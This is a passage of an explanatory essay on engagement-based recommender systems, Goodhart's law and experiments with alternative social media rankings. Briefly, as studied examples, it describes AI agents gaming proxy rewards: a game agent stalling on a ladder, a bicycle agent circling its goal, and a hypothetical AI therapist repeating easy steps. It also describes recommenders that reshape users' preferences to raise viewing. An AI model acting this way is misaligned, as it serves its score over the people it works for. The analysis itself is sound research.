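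People like and repost things they agree with, but they often reply in order to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, but X's 2023 code gave them far more weight than likes. Epstein and colleagues therefore propose a feedback loop in which a user replies angrily to a post, the algorithm learns to show her more like it, and she replies again. Democrats may be more exposed to this loop because they come across more posts to argue with. Posts with high engagement on X tend to express values closer to those of Republicans.

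The evidence for the mismatch is stronger than the evidence for this explanation. A second, preregistered study with the same design found a correlation of −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans. But the data on what individuals did come from just 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people. If 6.8% of those were replies, the figures for replies are based on about 65. X may also have changed how much weight it gives replies between the 2023 release and the autumn of 2024. Epstein and colleagues say that the mechanism still needs a causal test. Epstein declined to speculate about the cause of the gap between the parties in an interview for Gault's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026).

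People may also want to see posts whose values they don't share. A user who cares about tolerance might think it important to know what intolerant people are writing, and to answer them. Her reply would then be deliberate, and she would stand by it, even though the post scores badly on her values. Milli and colleagues asked people whether they wanted to see each post, but this study didn't.

X may have changed its feed since the study. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, says the company adjusted the algorithm after the results came out and that recommendations of enraging posts have fallen by an order of magnitude, according to the Chinese technology site ITHome (*斯坦福大学研究*, 2026). Repeating the audit on the current feed would test his claim.

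Even if the feedback loop turns out to be wrong, the study shows that behaviour and stated wishes are not always at odds. The accounts people followed and the posts they reposted fitted their stated values fairly well. An operator trying to infer what people want from their behaviour could learn more from follows and reposts than from angry replies.

### Should the reflective self always win?

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective self's preferences are the user's actual preferences. This assumption is reasonable in a model, but people can dispute it.

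Survey answers may not reflect considered judgement, because people often give them very little thought. By the twentieth post, a participant in the Twitter audit may have been clicking "yes" or "no" almost as quickly as she would have clicked "like". People can also give an answer that fits the person they would like to be. For example, someone can ask for serious journalism in a survey without having to spend an hour of the evening reading it.

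*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* reports an experiment with two algorithms, one that recommended what people actually wanted and one that recommended what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the recommendations based on their actual preferences, and enjoyed them more. But with recommendations based on their ideal preferences, they felt better off, thought their time was better spent, and were more willing to pay for the service and use it again.

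Anyone who thinks a good life consists of enjoyable moments could count this in favour of the impulsive self. If interests are defined by considered judgement, the result favours the ideal recommendations, since people endorsed them afterwards. Their willingness to pay is helpful evidence because it is closer to a choice than a statement about ideals is. Still, people who have just received something worthy may feel some pressure to say it did them good.

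A person's ideals can also conflict with the interests of others. The re-ranked Twitter feed gave people what they said they wanted, but it also cut out posts from the other side. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes controls that let people set how much weight their feed gives to each of Schwartz's basic values, the framework behind the questionnaire in the X study. In two experiments, with 141 and 250 people, users built feeds that reflected the values they chose and differed substantially from engagement-driven feeds. This shows that people can express their values through a ranking, but not whether using such a feed over time would be good for them or for anyone else. Experiments that change people's live feeds for weeks can get closer to an answer.

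Even on reflection, people may want some trivial entertainment. Ana, asked on a Sunday morning, might say that ten minutes of celebrity quarrels after work is fine but an hour is too much. A system that maximized her watch time would give her the hour, and one that maximized her star ratings would give her no quarrels.

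## Why can a good measure turn bad when a system maximizes it?

After the first ten minutes of celebrity quarrels, Ana's viewing time is no longer a decent guide to what she wants, so a system that keeps increasing it will eventually stop helping her. Economists call the general pattern *Goodhart's law*, after Charles Goodhart, who remarked in 1975 that statistical relationships tend to stop holding once a central bank relies on them to manage the economy. The everyday version is that a measure becomes less accurate once people try to maximize it.

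The law doesn't explain why this happens. There are several mechanisms, and they need different remedies.

### When the objective leaves something out

Suppose a feed shows a user named Ben 100 posts a week, of which *x* are video clips and *y* are posts from his friends. He likes both, but each extra post of one kind adds less than the one before. Let the value of the feed to him be

√*x* + √*y*, with *x* + *y* = 100

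The operator can measure only how many clips he watches, so the objective is to maximize *x*. The feed starts with 20 clips.

| Clips (*x*, the proxy) | Friends' posts (*y*) | True value to Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 90 | 10 | 12.6 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

If the operator surveyed Ben at 50 clips, Ben would say the feed had improved, and the operator might conclude that clips are a good proxy for Ben's satisfaction. By 80 clips the improvement is gone, and at 100 Ben is much worse off than at the start, although the proxy has risen fivefold.

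*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a general model of this problem. A person cares about several attributes of the world and is better off when any of them rises, but the attributes compete for limited resources, such as money or attention. A machine changes the world step by step to increase an objective that includes only some of the attributes.

They prove that if this process settles down, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could raise its score by lowering that attribute a little and using the freed resources on one that the score includes, so the process would not yet have settled.

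That need not be a disaster, since some minimums are harmless. Their main theorem gives the conditions under which it is one. Pick any level of welfare, however low. Maximizing an incomplete objective will eventually push the person below that level if two conditions hold:

- Among the possible states of the world, those that give the person at least a given level of welfare form a compact set, for every level. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.
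- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

The first condition tends to hold when further increases in each attribute add less and less to the person's welfare for the resources they use. If this condition fails, the guarantee fails too, because a machine can then maximize some incomplete objective while the person's welfare keeps returning to an acceptable level.

The harm Ben's feed can do him is limited, because he can't see fewer than zero posts from friends and the value never drops below 10. The damage from leaving something out of a measure depends on how far that thing can fall and how much the fall hurts. A route planner does little damage by ignoring scenery but could kill someone by ignoring flooded roads.

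Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also apply the model to recommendations. A designer cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The best choice is 5 of each, for a total of 20. A system that counts only revenue and engagement quality would raise each to about 7.1 and reduce the other two to zero, which lowers the total to 14.1. Since the four attributes are interchangeable, choosing a different pair wouldn't help.

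### Changing the objective in time

One remedy is to make the machine hold every omitted attribute constant while it improves the ones it counts. A rise in a suitable proxy is then a real gain. But all 100 places in Ben's feed are full, so this rule would forbid any change to the number of clips, including the 30 extra clips that would have helped him. The machine would also have to protect things that nobody has listed, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect to remain difficult.

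The other remedy is to keep changing the objective. If the machine might waste resources, lowering something valuable for almost no gain elsewhere, the only safe instruction is to switch it off immediately. If it wastes nothing, the operator can do better by basing the objective on the attributes that currently have the highest *sensitivity*, the extra value a person gets from an attribute per unit of resources it uses. The paper proves that small gains on such a proxy are also gains in true value.

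When Ben's feed has 20 clips, one more clip adds about 0.11 to the true value, and losing a friend's post to make room for it subtracts about 0.06, so clips are the right thing to count. At 50 clips the gain and the loss are equal, and the operator should stop adding more. Until then, the clip count works well as a proxy even though it covers only half of what Ben cares about.

The two remedies also work together. If the operator repeatedly selects the most and least sensitive attributes as the objective, and the machine holds all the others constant, the process reaches the best possible state.

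This assumes that people can change the objective faster than the machine changes the world, and that the machine doesn't interfere. They also need some evidence about what the objective omits. An operator who never asks Ben about his friends' posts can't tell 50 clips from 90. An occasional survey would be enough to show whether his satisfaction was rising or falling.

### Mistaking a step for the goal

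An objective can also fail by including too much. Designers often reward progress towards a goal as well as the goal itself, because a system that gets feedback along the way learns faster. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that even a small reward for an intermediate step can make a system stay at that step permanently.

Their example has three states. In the common state nothing happens and the system earns 0. Each time it tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability *ε* and arrives at the intermediate step, which costs it 1. From there it can stay, at a cost of 1 each time, or move on to the goal, which earns a large reward *M* and returns it to the common state. The best policy is always to move on, and its average reward per turn is

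*ε*(*M* − 1)/(1 + 2*ε*)

With *ε* = 0.01 and *M* = 100, that comes to 0.97. Suppose the proxy's rewards are correct for the common state and the goal, but its reward for the intermediate step is *M*/20 = 5 instead of −1.

| What the system does | Average true reward | Average proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always moves on | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Stays at the intermediate step | −1 | 5 |

A system that maximizes the proxy stays at the intermediate step, where its average is −1, the worst possible in this example. With these numbers, any proxy reward above 0.99 for the step would trap the system there, and 0.99 is less than 1% of the reward for reaching the goal.

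A proxy learned from people's choices can confuse what they value for its own sake with what they value for its effects. Marklund and colleagues imagine an assistant that watches Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. If she dislikes them, she would like the assistant to find a healthier ice cream, but an assistant that takes her choice as a sign of enjoyment will cook more vegetables. They prove that a common method of learning rewards from choices makes this mistake completely in a simple setting where people compare single steps, because the reward it learns for each state reflects everything the person expects to follow from that state.

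In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. An agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there, because the reward gave it credit for being close to success. In a 1998 experiment, designers rewarded a system for steering a bicycle closer to a destination, and it learned to ride around the destination indefinitely.

A task is vulnerable when its goal is hard to reach again and a step towards it is easy to repeat but worth little in itself. Marklund and colleagues give the hypothetical case of an AI therapist for obsessive compulsive disorder. A human therapist might ask a patient to resist washing their hands for one minute, then for longer and longer. An AI therapist that earned reward for each short success could keep repeating the one-minute exercise forever, because a cured patient would leave and bring it no more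 reward. Job-matching services seem to have the same features, because a recruiter can send a candidate any number of messages, but someone who finds a job may stop logging in.

The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect their exact definition of the error to be too strict for real systems. They leave open how often the problem occurs outside games. A company would probably notice a therapist that never got past one minute and fix it, though another misplaced reward might be harder to spot.

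### When a popularity chart measures itself

Ben's tastes stayed the same while the feed changed, but real users respond to what a system shows them. Lerman describes a loop in which an algorithm learns from people's behaviour, and what it then shows them affects what they do next. Small early differences can grow large as the loop repeats.

The classic demonstration is MusicLab, a website where visitors could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, by Salganik, Dodds and Watts, reports two experiments with a total of 14,341 participants. In each experiment, some people saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest entered one of eight separate "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every world started with the same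 songs and no downloads, so any differences between worlds came from chance and people influencing one another.

The first experiment showed the songs in a random order, and the second sorted them by downloads. *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) gives the figures below for people who could see the download counts. The Gini coefficient measures inequality, from 0 when every song has the same number of downloads to about 1 when one song has them all.

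| | Random order | Sorted by downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a visitor played the most popular song | about 20% | almost 50% |
| Chance that a visitor played a song of middling popularity | about 7% | about 5% |
| Gini coefficient across the eight worlds | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.45 to 0.56 |

Among visitors to the second experiment who saw no counts, the coefficient was only 0.19. A song's success also varied more between worlds than between random halves of the group that saw no counts. Sorting seemed to increase this unpredictability by about 50%, though that particular difference narrowly missed statistical significance. *Lockdown*, by the band 52metro, came 26th out of 48 among people who chose without seeing counts. It finished first in one world and 40th in another, according to *Is Justin Timberlake a Product of Cumulative Advantage?*

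When people choose songs independently, downloads are a fair measure of how much they like each one. Once the site sorts songs by downloads, the count also reflects a song's place on the page, which depends on earlier downloads. Downloads then become a worse measure of how much people like a song, even if nobody cheats and tastes stay the same.

Lerman writes that quality poorly predicted popularity in MusicLab, which slightly overstates the original finding. Better-liked songs did better on average. The best rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the songs in between could get almost any result.

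The finding has held up fairly well in other experiments. Salganik and Watts repeated the second experiment with 2,930 people who were older, more international and harder to please, and got similar results. Epstein, Groh and colleagues (2021), in *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends*, found the same pattern when people voted for pictures of AI-generated hybrid animals. They also discuss a laboratory experiment in which popularity information had no effect. It used only ten songs, so participants had time to try them all and didn't need other people's choices as a guide. In this respect, a feed with millions of posts is much more like MusicLab.

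Other work suggests a remedy. In MusicLab, a song's popularity affected whether people tried it, but not whether they downloaded it once they were listening. The share of listeners who download a song is therefore a better measure of its appeal than its total downloads. *On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (2015) models the same market mathematically and finds that when songs are ranked by quality, the best ones predictably become the big hits, even though people still influence one another.

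### What people learn to post

The songs in MusicLab stayed the same throughout, but people on social media can change what they post. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that when feeds rank by engagement, some messages are rewarded, people who post learn which messages spread, and what is available to read gradually changes.

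If a feed gives replies a high weight, someone who wants an audience has a reason to end each post with a provocative question. Replies may at first have been a sign of interesting conversation, but they become a sign that people have learned to provoke them. X evidently expects this, since it wrote code to stop counting predicted replies for posts written to provoke them.

This effect is hard to detect with an ordinary A/B test. If a company gives half its users a new ranking for a month, both halves still read posts by people who learned their habits under the old one. Posters have little reason to change when only part of their audience gets the new ranking. Clementson argues that studies can therefore find little short-term effect on readers' beliefs even while ranking seriously harms the supply of information. To test this, researchers could give whole communities different rankings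 for long enough that posters adapt, then compare what people write.

Clementson's article is a commentary and does not establish how large the effect is. *Ranking for engagement*, by Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, uses a formal model to show how a feedback loop between users' behaviour and an algorithm's ranking can amplify misinformation when the algorithm gives more weight to likes and reshares. But publishers used scandal to attract readers long before feeds existed, so some of what people blame on ranking would happen without it.

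### Systems that change what people want

A system can also raise its score by changing the people it serves. Suppose Ben would watch 4 minutes a day if the app showed him cooking lessons, and 3 minutes if it showed him celebrity quarrels. After a week of only quarrels, however, he would come to like them and watch 9 minutes a day.

An app that maximizes his viewing over one week chooses cooking, which would bring 28 minutes, over quarrels, which would bring 21. Over ten weeks, cooking would bring 280 minutes and quarrels 21 + 9 × 63 = 588, so an app that plans ten weeks ahead chooses quarrels. It can do this without any concept of manipulation, just by predicting viewing well over a longer period. Companies lengthen that period for a good reason, to avoid sacrificing users' long-term satisfaction for a quick click.

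In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Micah Carroll and colleagues propose estimating, before a recommender is deployed, how it would change its users' preferences, and penalizing changes that go beyond those a system judged to be safe would cause. They tested this on simulated users, and someone still has to decide which changes count as safe.

That decision is hard because the ten-week app served Ben badly by his original taste but gave him what he likes now. Always using people's original tastes would rule out changes they are glad of, such as learning to enjoy opera. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) compares eight ways of defining what a system should do when preferences can change. Each either permitted influence that people might not want or restricted the system so much that it could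 do little for them. Considered judgement helps somewhat, since Ben could say whether he is glad that his taste changed, but the app may have influenced that judgement too.

### Do real systems push hard enough to do harm?

The theorems describe what happens when a machine maximizes its objective completely, which no company's machine does. A feed can choose only among posts that exist, its predictions are poor, and engineers add rules for variety and quality. An imperfect proxy is also often much better than none. *Ranking by engagement* (2023) points out that people have long used bestseller lists and music charts because attention is limited, and that a random selection would be inefficient. Netflix's estimate that random titles would cut engagement by 16% supports this, at least to the extent that engagement reflects what viewers want.

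Some of the feared harms are also hard to find. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* (Garrett, 2026) combined surveys with records of people's online activity in two large studies, one on the 2020 US election and one on the COVID-19 pandemic. Using Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram was not associated with a significant decline in Americans' ability to tell true claims from false ones. This is good evidence that using these platforms didn't make people much worse at recognizing falsehoods. It can't rule out Clementson's effect, because a change in the supply of information could also reach people who rarely use the platforms. It also doesn't show whether people spent their time as they would have liked.

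Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result about small gains explains why the optimists are often right. Maximizing a proxy helps as long as a little more of what it measures is worth more than what the system gives up to get it. For example, if a new service shows people almost nothing they like, maximizing nearly any sensible measure of interest will improve it.

But weak optimization can add up. Suppose the operator of Ben's feed adds one clip at a time and keeps each change because viewing rises. Going from 20 clips to 21 makes Ben slightly better off. Going from 50 to 51 makes him worse off by less than 0.001, too little for any survey to detect. The last step, from 99 to 100, makes him worse off by 0.95, which is more than he gained from the first 30 steps together. All 80 tests count as successes, and the harm is smallest just after the peak at 50 clips, when it would be easiest to reverse.

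The pessimists are therefore more likely to be right about a system whose operator has pursued the same number for years, especially if posters have had time to adapt and the things the number leaves out can get much worse. An operator can look for the turning point by tracking something the system does not maximize, such as the share of randomly sampled users who say their time was well spent. If viewing keeps rising while that share levels off, the feed may already be near 50 clips.

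## What happens when a social media feed is given a different objective?

An operator who suspects that Ben's feed has gone past 50 clips can give it a different objective and see what happens. Outside researchers have also done this on live feeds, sometimes with the company's help and sometimes by rearranging posts inside people's web browsers. Most of them studied *affective polarization*, which means liking supporters of one's own party and disliking supporters of the other. To measure it, they ask people to rate their feelings toward each group from 0 degrees (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

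Polarization matters to society, but a feed can reduce it without making users any happier with what they see. Interpreting the experiments requires looking at both polarization and user satisfaction.

### Switching the ranking off

During the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to test several changes to users' feeds. Some users got a chronological feed, while others saw fewer reshared posts or fewer posts from sources that shared their politics. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of these changes affected polarization. The chronological feed did change the political content people saw, and it lowered engagement.

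Ranking may have no political effect, or it may have effects that remain after it is switched off. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) argue for the second possibility in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023 they paid American X users to stay on either the "For You" feed or the chronological feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. About three quarters of the 4,965 people who finished had been using "For You" beforehand and the rest the chronological feed, so the researchers could study switches in both directions.

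People who switched from the chronological feed to "For You" engaged more with X (by 0.14 SD) and gave more conservative answers about policy and current events (by 0.12 SD). They were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president. People who switched the other way showed no comparable change. Neither switch affected polarization (how much people dislike their political opponents).

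The difference between the two directions probably comes from whom people follow. "For You" introduced users to conservative activists, and those who followed them kept doing so after switching to the chronological feed, so the ranking still influenced what they saw. This may be why the 2020 experiments found nothing. However, the evidence about switching "For You" on comes from about 1,200 people who had been using the chronological feed when most users were not, and they may respond differently.

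### Rewarding posts that both sides like

A chronological feed can't favour the posts that do people good. *Bridging-based ranking* tries to, by favouring posts that people on both sides of a political divide approve of. Suppose equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans have seen two posts:

| | Democrats who approve | Republicans who approve | Average | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post C | 80% | 10% | 45% | 10% |
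| Post D | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

A feed that ranks posts by their number of approvals puts post C first, but post D comes first under a simple bridging rule that scores each post by its approval in the party that likes it less.

The largest test of this idea is the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, whose results appeared in March 2026. Its organizers held a competition for new ways to rank posts, selected three with help from expert judges, and added two of their own.

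| Ranking | What it did to the feed |
|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that software rated as compassionate, curious or well reasoned |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, attacks on people's identity and moral outrage |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals sided with typically conservative views, or the reverse |
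| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts on political and social issues with ones that a language model expected both average Democrats and average Republicans to value |
| Add News | Inserted news on topics that interested the user, from 95 credible outlets of varied politics |

Only Diverse Approval works like the rule that favours post D. The two Uprank rankings score posts on how they are written, regardless of who approves of them.

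The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025 and covered Facebook, X and Reddit. Participants installed a browser extension on their computers. When they opened a feed, the extension sent the posts to the researchers' server, which reordered, removed or added some and sent them back. The server took half a second for every participant, so that differences in loading speed couldn't distort the comparison. Two sevenths of participants kept the platforms' own ranking, and for each alternative ranking, a different seventh of participants received it.

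The main analysis, planned in advance, combined all five alternatives. The new rankings reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 SD. If scores follow a bell curve, that moves an average person past about 1% of other people. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by 1.5 degrees. Polarization in the United States has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year for four decades, so Stray and colleagues compare the effect to reversing two and a half years of growth. Part of the drop came from people feeling cooler towards their own party, which some people would not consider an improvement.

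I think the polarization result is likely real, but not certain. It passed the usual significance test, which a change with no real effect would pass 5% of the time. But the experiment had ten main outcomes, and with ten independent tests the chance of at least one such false positive is about 40%. All five rankings moved polarization in the same direction, which supports the result, though only Add News (0.044 SD) and Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic (0.042 SD) had significant effects on their own. The experiment was too small to tell which of the five works best.

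The rankings had no significant effect on empathy between the parties or on support for political violence. Add News didn't improve people's knowledge of the news. Trust in people generally rose by 1.7 points out of 100.

Daily time spent fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes, or 19 seconds, on X. The researchers don't know why X was different. The increase shows that, at least on X, a feed can be less divisive without people spending less time on the site. It also means that X's own ranking wasn't already keeping people there for as long as possible. X's published formula adds up predicted actions such as likes and replies, and the feed with the most replies need not be the one that people read for longest.

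### Who stayed in the experiment

The extension had 17,095 installations, but only 9,386 people kept it for at least a week, and the researchers analysed this group. The last survey, in January 2025, had 3,739 responses, far fewer than the roughly 12,000 the researchers had hoped for at best.

People left the groups with new rankings and the group with the ordinary feed at similar rates, so the results are less likely to simply reflect unhappy users quitting the new feeds. Stray and colleagues got similar results whether they counted everyone who had kept the extension for two days or only those who had kept it for two weeks. But people who tolerate a research extension for months may not be typical. In addition, 62% of the sample were Democrats or leaned Democratic, and the study included only people who did at least 30% of their social media use on a desktop computer.

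Google's Jigsaw unit made the software that rated posts for the two Uprank rankings, and partly funded those two tests. The Add News result doesn't depend on that software.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

An earlier experiment changed less of the feed and looked for effects over a shorter period. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,256 American X users in the summer before the 2024 election for *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. Participants used their ordinary feeds for three days. A browser extension then rearranged some participants' feeds for seven days and left the others unchanged.

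A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between parties. A post with at least four of them counted as polarizing. About one in ten of the posts that participants saw met this threshold.

In one group of 727 people, the extension pushed these posts far down the feed for about half, who saw 91% fewer of them than the rest. The day after the experiment, the people who saw fewer posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than those with unchanged feeds. In a separate group of 529, the extension added about 11 such posts a day to some people's feeds, and those people felt 2.5 degrees colder. Because feelings moved in opposite directions when people saw fewer posts and when they saw more, the posts themselves are the most likely cause.

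The two experiments' results are not directly comparable because they measured different things. Piccardi and colleagues measured warmth towards the other party, whereas the 1.5 degrees in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge is a change in the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other. For example, someone who feels one degree warmer towards opponents and half a degree cooler towards allies has narrowed that gap by 1.5 degrees.

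Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on engagement. They conclude that any effect would be small, but their figures make that less certain. People shown fewer polarizing posts liked 4.15% of the posts they saw, compared with 4.96% among people with ordinary feeds. The difference could easily be chance in a sample of this size, but if it were real, it would be a drop of about a sixth, which few companies would ignore.

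Bluesky, a smaller network, lets outsiders build feeds for its users, so researchers could replace the whole ranking there. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (Brady and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 2,000 American partisans to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, one was chronological, and one gave less weight to politically extreme users.

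Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed contained 5.1% more moralized, emotional posts about political groups before the election and 23.1% more afterwards. After the election, it also raised perceived dislike of the opposing party by about 4.5 points. The feed that played down extreme users contained 6 to 7% fewer of these posts than the engagement feed, but didn't significantly reduce animosity.

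That last result doesn't contradict the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. The researchers chose a sample large enough to detect effects of about 0.2 SD, so they would probably have missed an effect as small as the 0.027 SD that the Challenge found.

### Were users any happier?

In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Their combined score on four questions about good and bad experiences there in the previous two weeks fell by 0.038 SD. General well-being, measured with questions such as whether people felt cheerful and woke up rested, didn't change.

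Add News (−0.068 SD) and Challenging Stereotypes (−0.064 SD) account for most of the fall. Both inserted posts from accounts that users didn't follow, and may have displaced posts they valued. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* adds that the team had no proper chance to test the rankings on users and improve them first. It also suggests that more news about the other party may be depressing.

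"Add News" had the largest estimated reduction in polarization, but also the largest fall in users' experience score. "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" reduced polarization nearly as much without a significant fall in that score, which makes it the most promising of the five for an operator who cares about both.

In other experiments, users' feelings improved or stayed the same. On X, people who saw fewer polarizing posts felt less angry (by 5 points out of 100) and less sad (by 3.7) while they were using the feed. These differences had disappeared by the final survey, and they felt no calmer at any time. Gauthier and colleagues found that switching "For You" on or off had no significant effect on life satisfaction.

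On Bluesky, engagement ranking made people enjoy the platform less after the election. The feed that gave extreme users less prominence maintained or improved people's enjoyment of the platform, even though they rated its posts as slightly less enjoyable. An operator who judged that feed by ratings of individual posts might have rejected it.

Users also can't easily tell whether a feed is misleading them. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* describes a 2026 study that tested this outside any live platform. A thousand Americans, half liberal and half conservative, stated their beliefs on six topics, read a feed of three posts and stated their beliefs again. Those whose feed favoured posts that their own political side had approved of had the least accurate and most polarized beliefs of any group, but they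 rated the posts they read as more "insightful".

Bridging-based ranking increased agreement between liberals and conservatives on some topics. A ranking designed to improve the accuracy of the group's judgements did so relative to both random and engagement-based feeds. But participants saw only three posts and couldn't scroll past them, so we can infer little about how large these effects would be in a real feed. The study is more useful as a warning about surveys. An operator that ranked posts by how insightful users rated them, instead of by engagement, could end up choosing the feed that misinformed users most.

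### Instagram's warning about chronological feeds

On 10 September 2026, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told Australian journalists that when people turn off its recommendations, engagement can fall by as much as 50% and satisfaction drops sharply (Constantin, 2026, *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*). Australia was considering a law that would require platforms to let users turn recommendations off. The briefing also promoted a series in which celebrities discuss how algorithms help them explore their interests (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram Chief warns against eliminating algorithms*).

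The reported evidence is Mosseri's own account. He said that companies, brands and publishers fill a chronological feed and drown out creators, and friends even more. *Instagram chief thinks a chronological feed is 'much worse'* (Schoon, 2026) quotes him as saying that people also "spend a lot less time on the platform". The explanation is plausible, since a feed sorted by date gives the most space to whoever posts most often. But "as much as 50%" is a maximum, and it means little without the average, how long the test ran and how Instagram chose the participants. If participants chose to switch, they may differ from people who didn't.

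Platforms can accurately measure the effects of changing a feed's objective. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) describes a control group of nearly 2 million daily active accounts that Twitter kept on a chronological feed. The researchers used it to show that the ranking amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of seven countries. A similar experiment with a satisfaction survey would settle most of the argument about Instagram.

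Other evidence supports Mosseri's claim that engagement falls, but not his claim about how much. Engagement also fell in the 2020 Meta experiment. On X, it fell by 0.06 standard deviations among people who switched "For You" off, but the drop was not statistically significant. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) models a chronological feed and finds less engagement on average, but more in about a third of months.

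Constantin objects that less engagement is what Australia's legislators want. This is a good answer to Mosseri's point about engagement, since a person who spends less time on Instagram may be better off, but it doesn't address the large fall in satisfaction, which would be a real loss to users. The fall may not be so steep everywhere, because participants in the 2023 Twitter audit only slightly preferred the ranked posts to the chronological ones.

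The length of the test also matters. Suppose Ana follows 200 brands because Instagram's ranking hides most of their posts. On her first day with a chronological feed, she sees all their posts and hates it. A month later, she may have unfollowed 150 brands and like the feed better than the old one, or she may have given up and gone back. A survey on the first day can't predict which will happen.

### Why small effects are hard to interpret

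The effect of 0.027 SD could be small because ranking hardly matters, or because the experiment could change only a small part of what participants saw. Most people use social media mainly on their phones, where the browser extensions didn't work. For a participant who did the minimum 30% of their social media use on a desktop, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge left the other 70% unchanged. If the effect grows in proportion to the share of the feed that changes, altering the whole feed would raise it to 0.027/0.3 = 0.09 SD for a group of such people. Even that would be small, and the true figure would probably be lower because many participants used desktops more than the minimum.

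Exposure was also short compared with the years people had already spent on ranked feeds. Piccardi and colleagues changed feeds for a week and can't say how long the extra warmth lasted. The six months in Stray and colleagues' study is much better. They cite industry experience that users take about three months to adjust to a new ranking, so their results probably don't depend on novelty. They also point out that other ways of reducing polarization, such as a single conversation or a video, have an average effect of 5.4 degrees, but it is doubtful how long the effect lasts and how many people these methods can reach. A platform, by contrast, can apply a new ranking to everyone and leave it on.

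People's attitudes may also change more slowly than their behaviour. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality*, compared Twitter's algorithmic and chronological timelines and found that attitudes lagged behind behaviour. They interpret this as a sign that attitudes resist changes to a feed. A survey after a few weeks could then miss an effect that builds up over years, though there may equally be no effect to find.

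The most important omission, which Clementson describes, is that politicians and journalists had no reason to post differently, because the new rankings reached only a few thousand readers. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team expects a larger benefit if a whole platform adopts its rankings, because people would have to post more constructively to reach an audience.

Posters might also learn to fool the software. The team had planned to reward nuance in the two Uprank rankings, but dropped the idea when it found that the software mostly rewarded long comments. On a platform that used this measure, people who wanted readers would learn to write longer comments. Some of the team are now building feeds for Bluesky and related apps, where users can choose their own ranking. If those feeds attract enough readers to be worth writing for, they could show whether posters adapt to the ranking.

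## What can designers, users and regulators do to close the gap?

Researchers can test a new ranking on volunteers, but only an operator can use it for everyone. Operators already include more than predicted clicks and likes in their ranking formulas. Users have gained new ways to say what they want, some of which governments have begun to require.

### Turning a value into a number

Before a ranking formula can favour honest headlines, someone has to express honesty as a number. Stray and colleagues described in 2021 how large companies usually do this. Designers identify and name a problem, such as clickbait. People label examples of it, and engineers use the labels to train a *classifier*, a model that estimates how likely a new item is to deserve the same label. The engineers can then subtract this estimate from the ranking score, use it to train the main model, or favour changes to the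 system that reduce clickbait.

Suppose Ana's video app subtracts 10 times the probability of clickbait from each video's predicted minutes. If the classifier gives the celebrity quarrels a probability of 0.8 and the bicycle lesson 0.05, the quarrels score 9 − 8 = 1 and the lesson scores 4 − 0.5 = 3.5.

Clickbait was one of the first problems that companies treated in this way. Early recommender systems chose items that people were likely to click on, which rewarded sensational titles. Yahoo and Facebook added simple measures, such as how long people stayed on a page after clicking. Facebook and the news app Flipboard later trained classifiers on examples that people had labeled, which worked better. Spotify's problem was that a few stars tend to get most of the listening, and both musicians and listeners can leave. The company defined a playlist as fair if it contained songs by artists of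 varying popularity.

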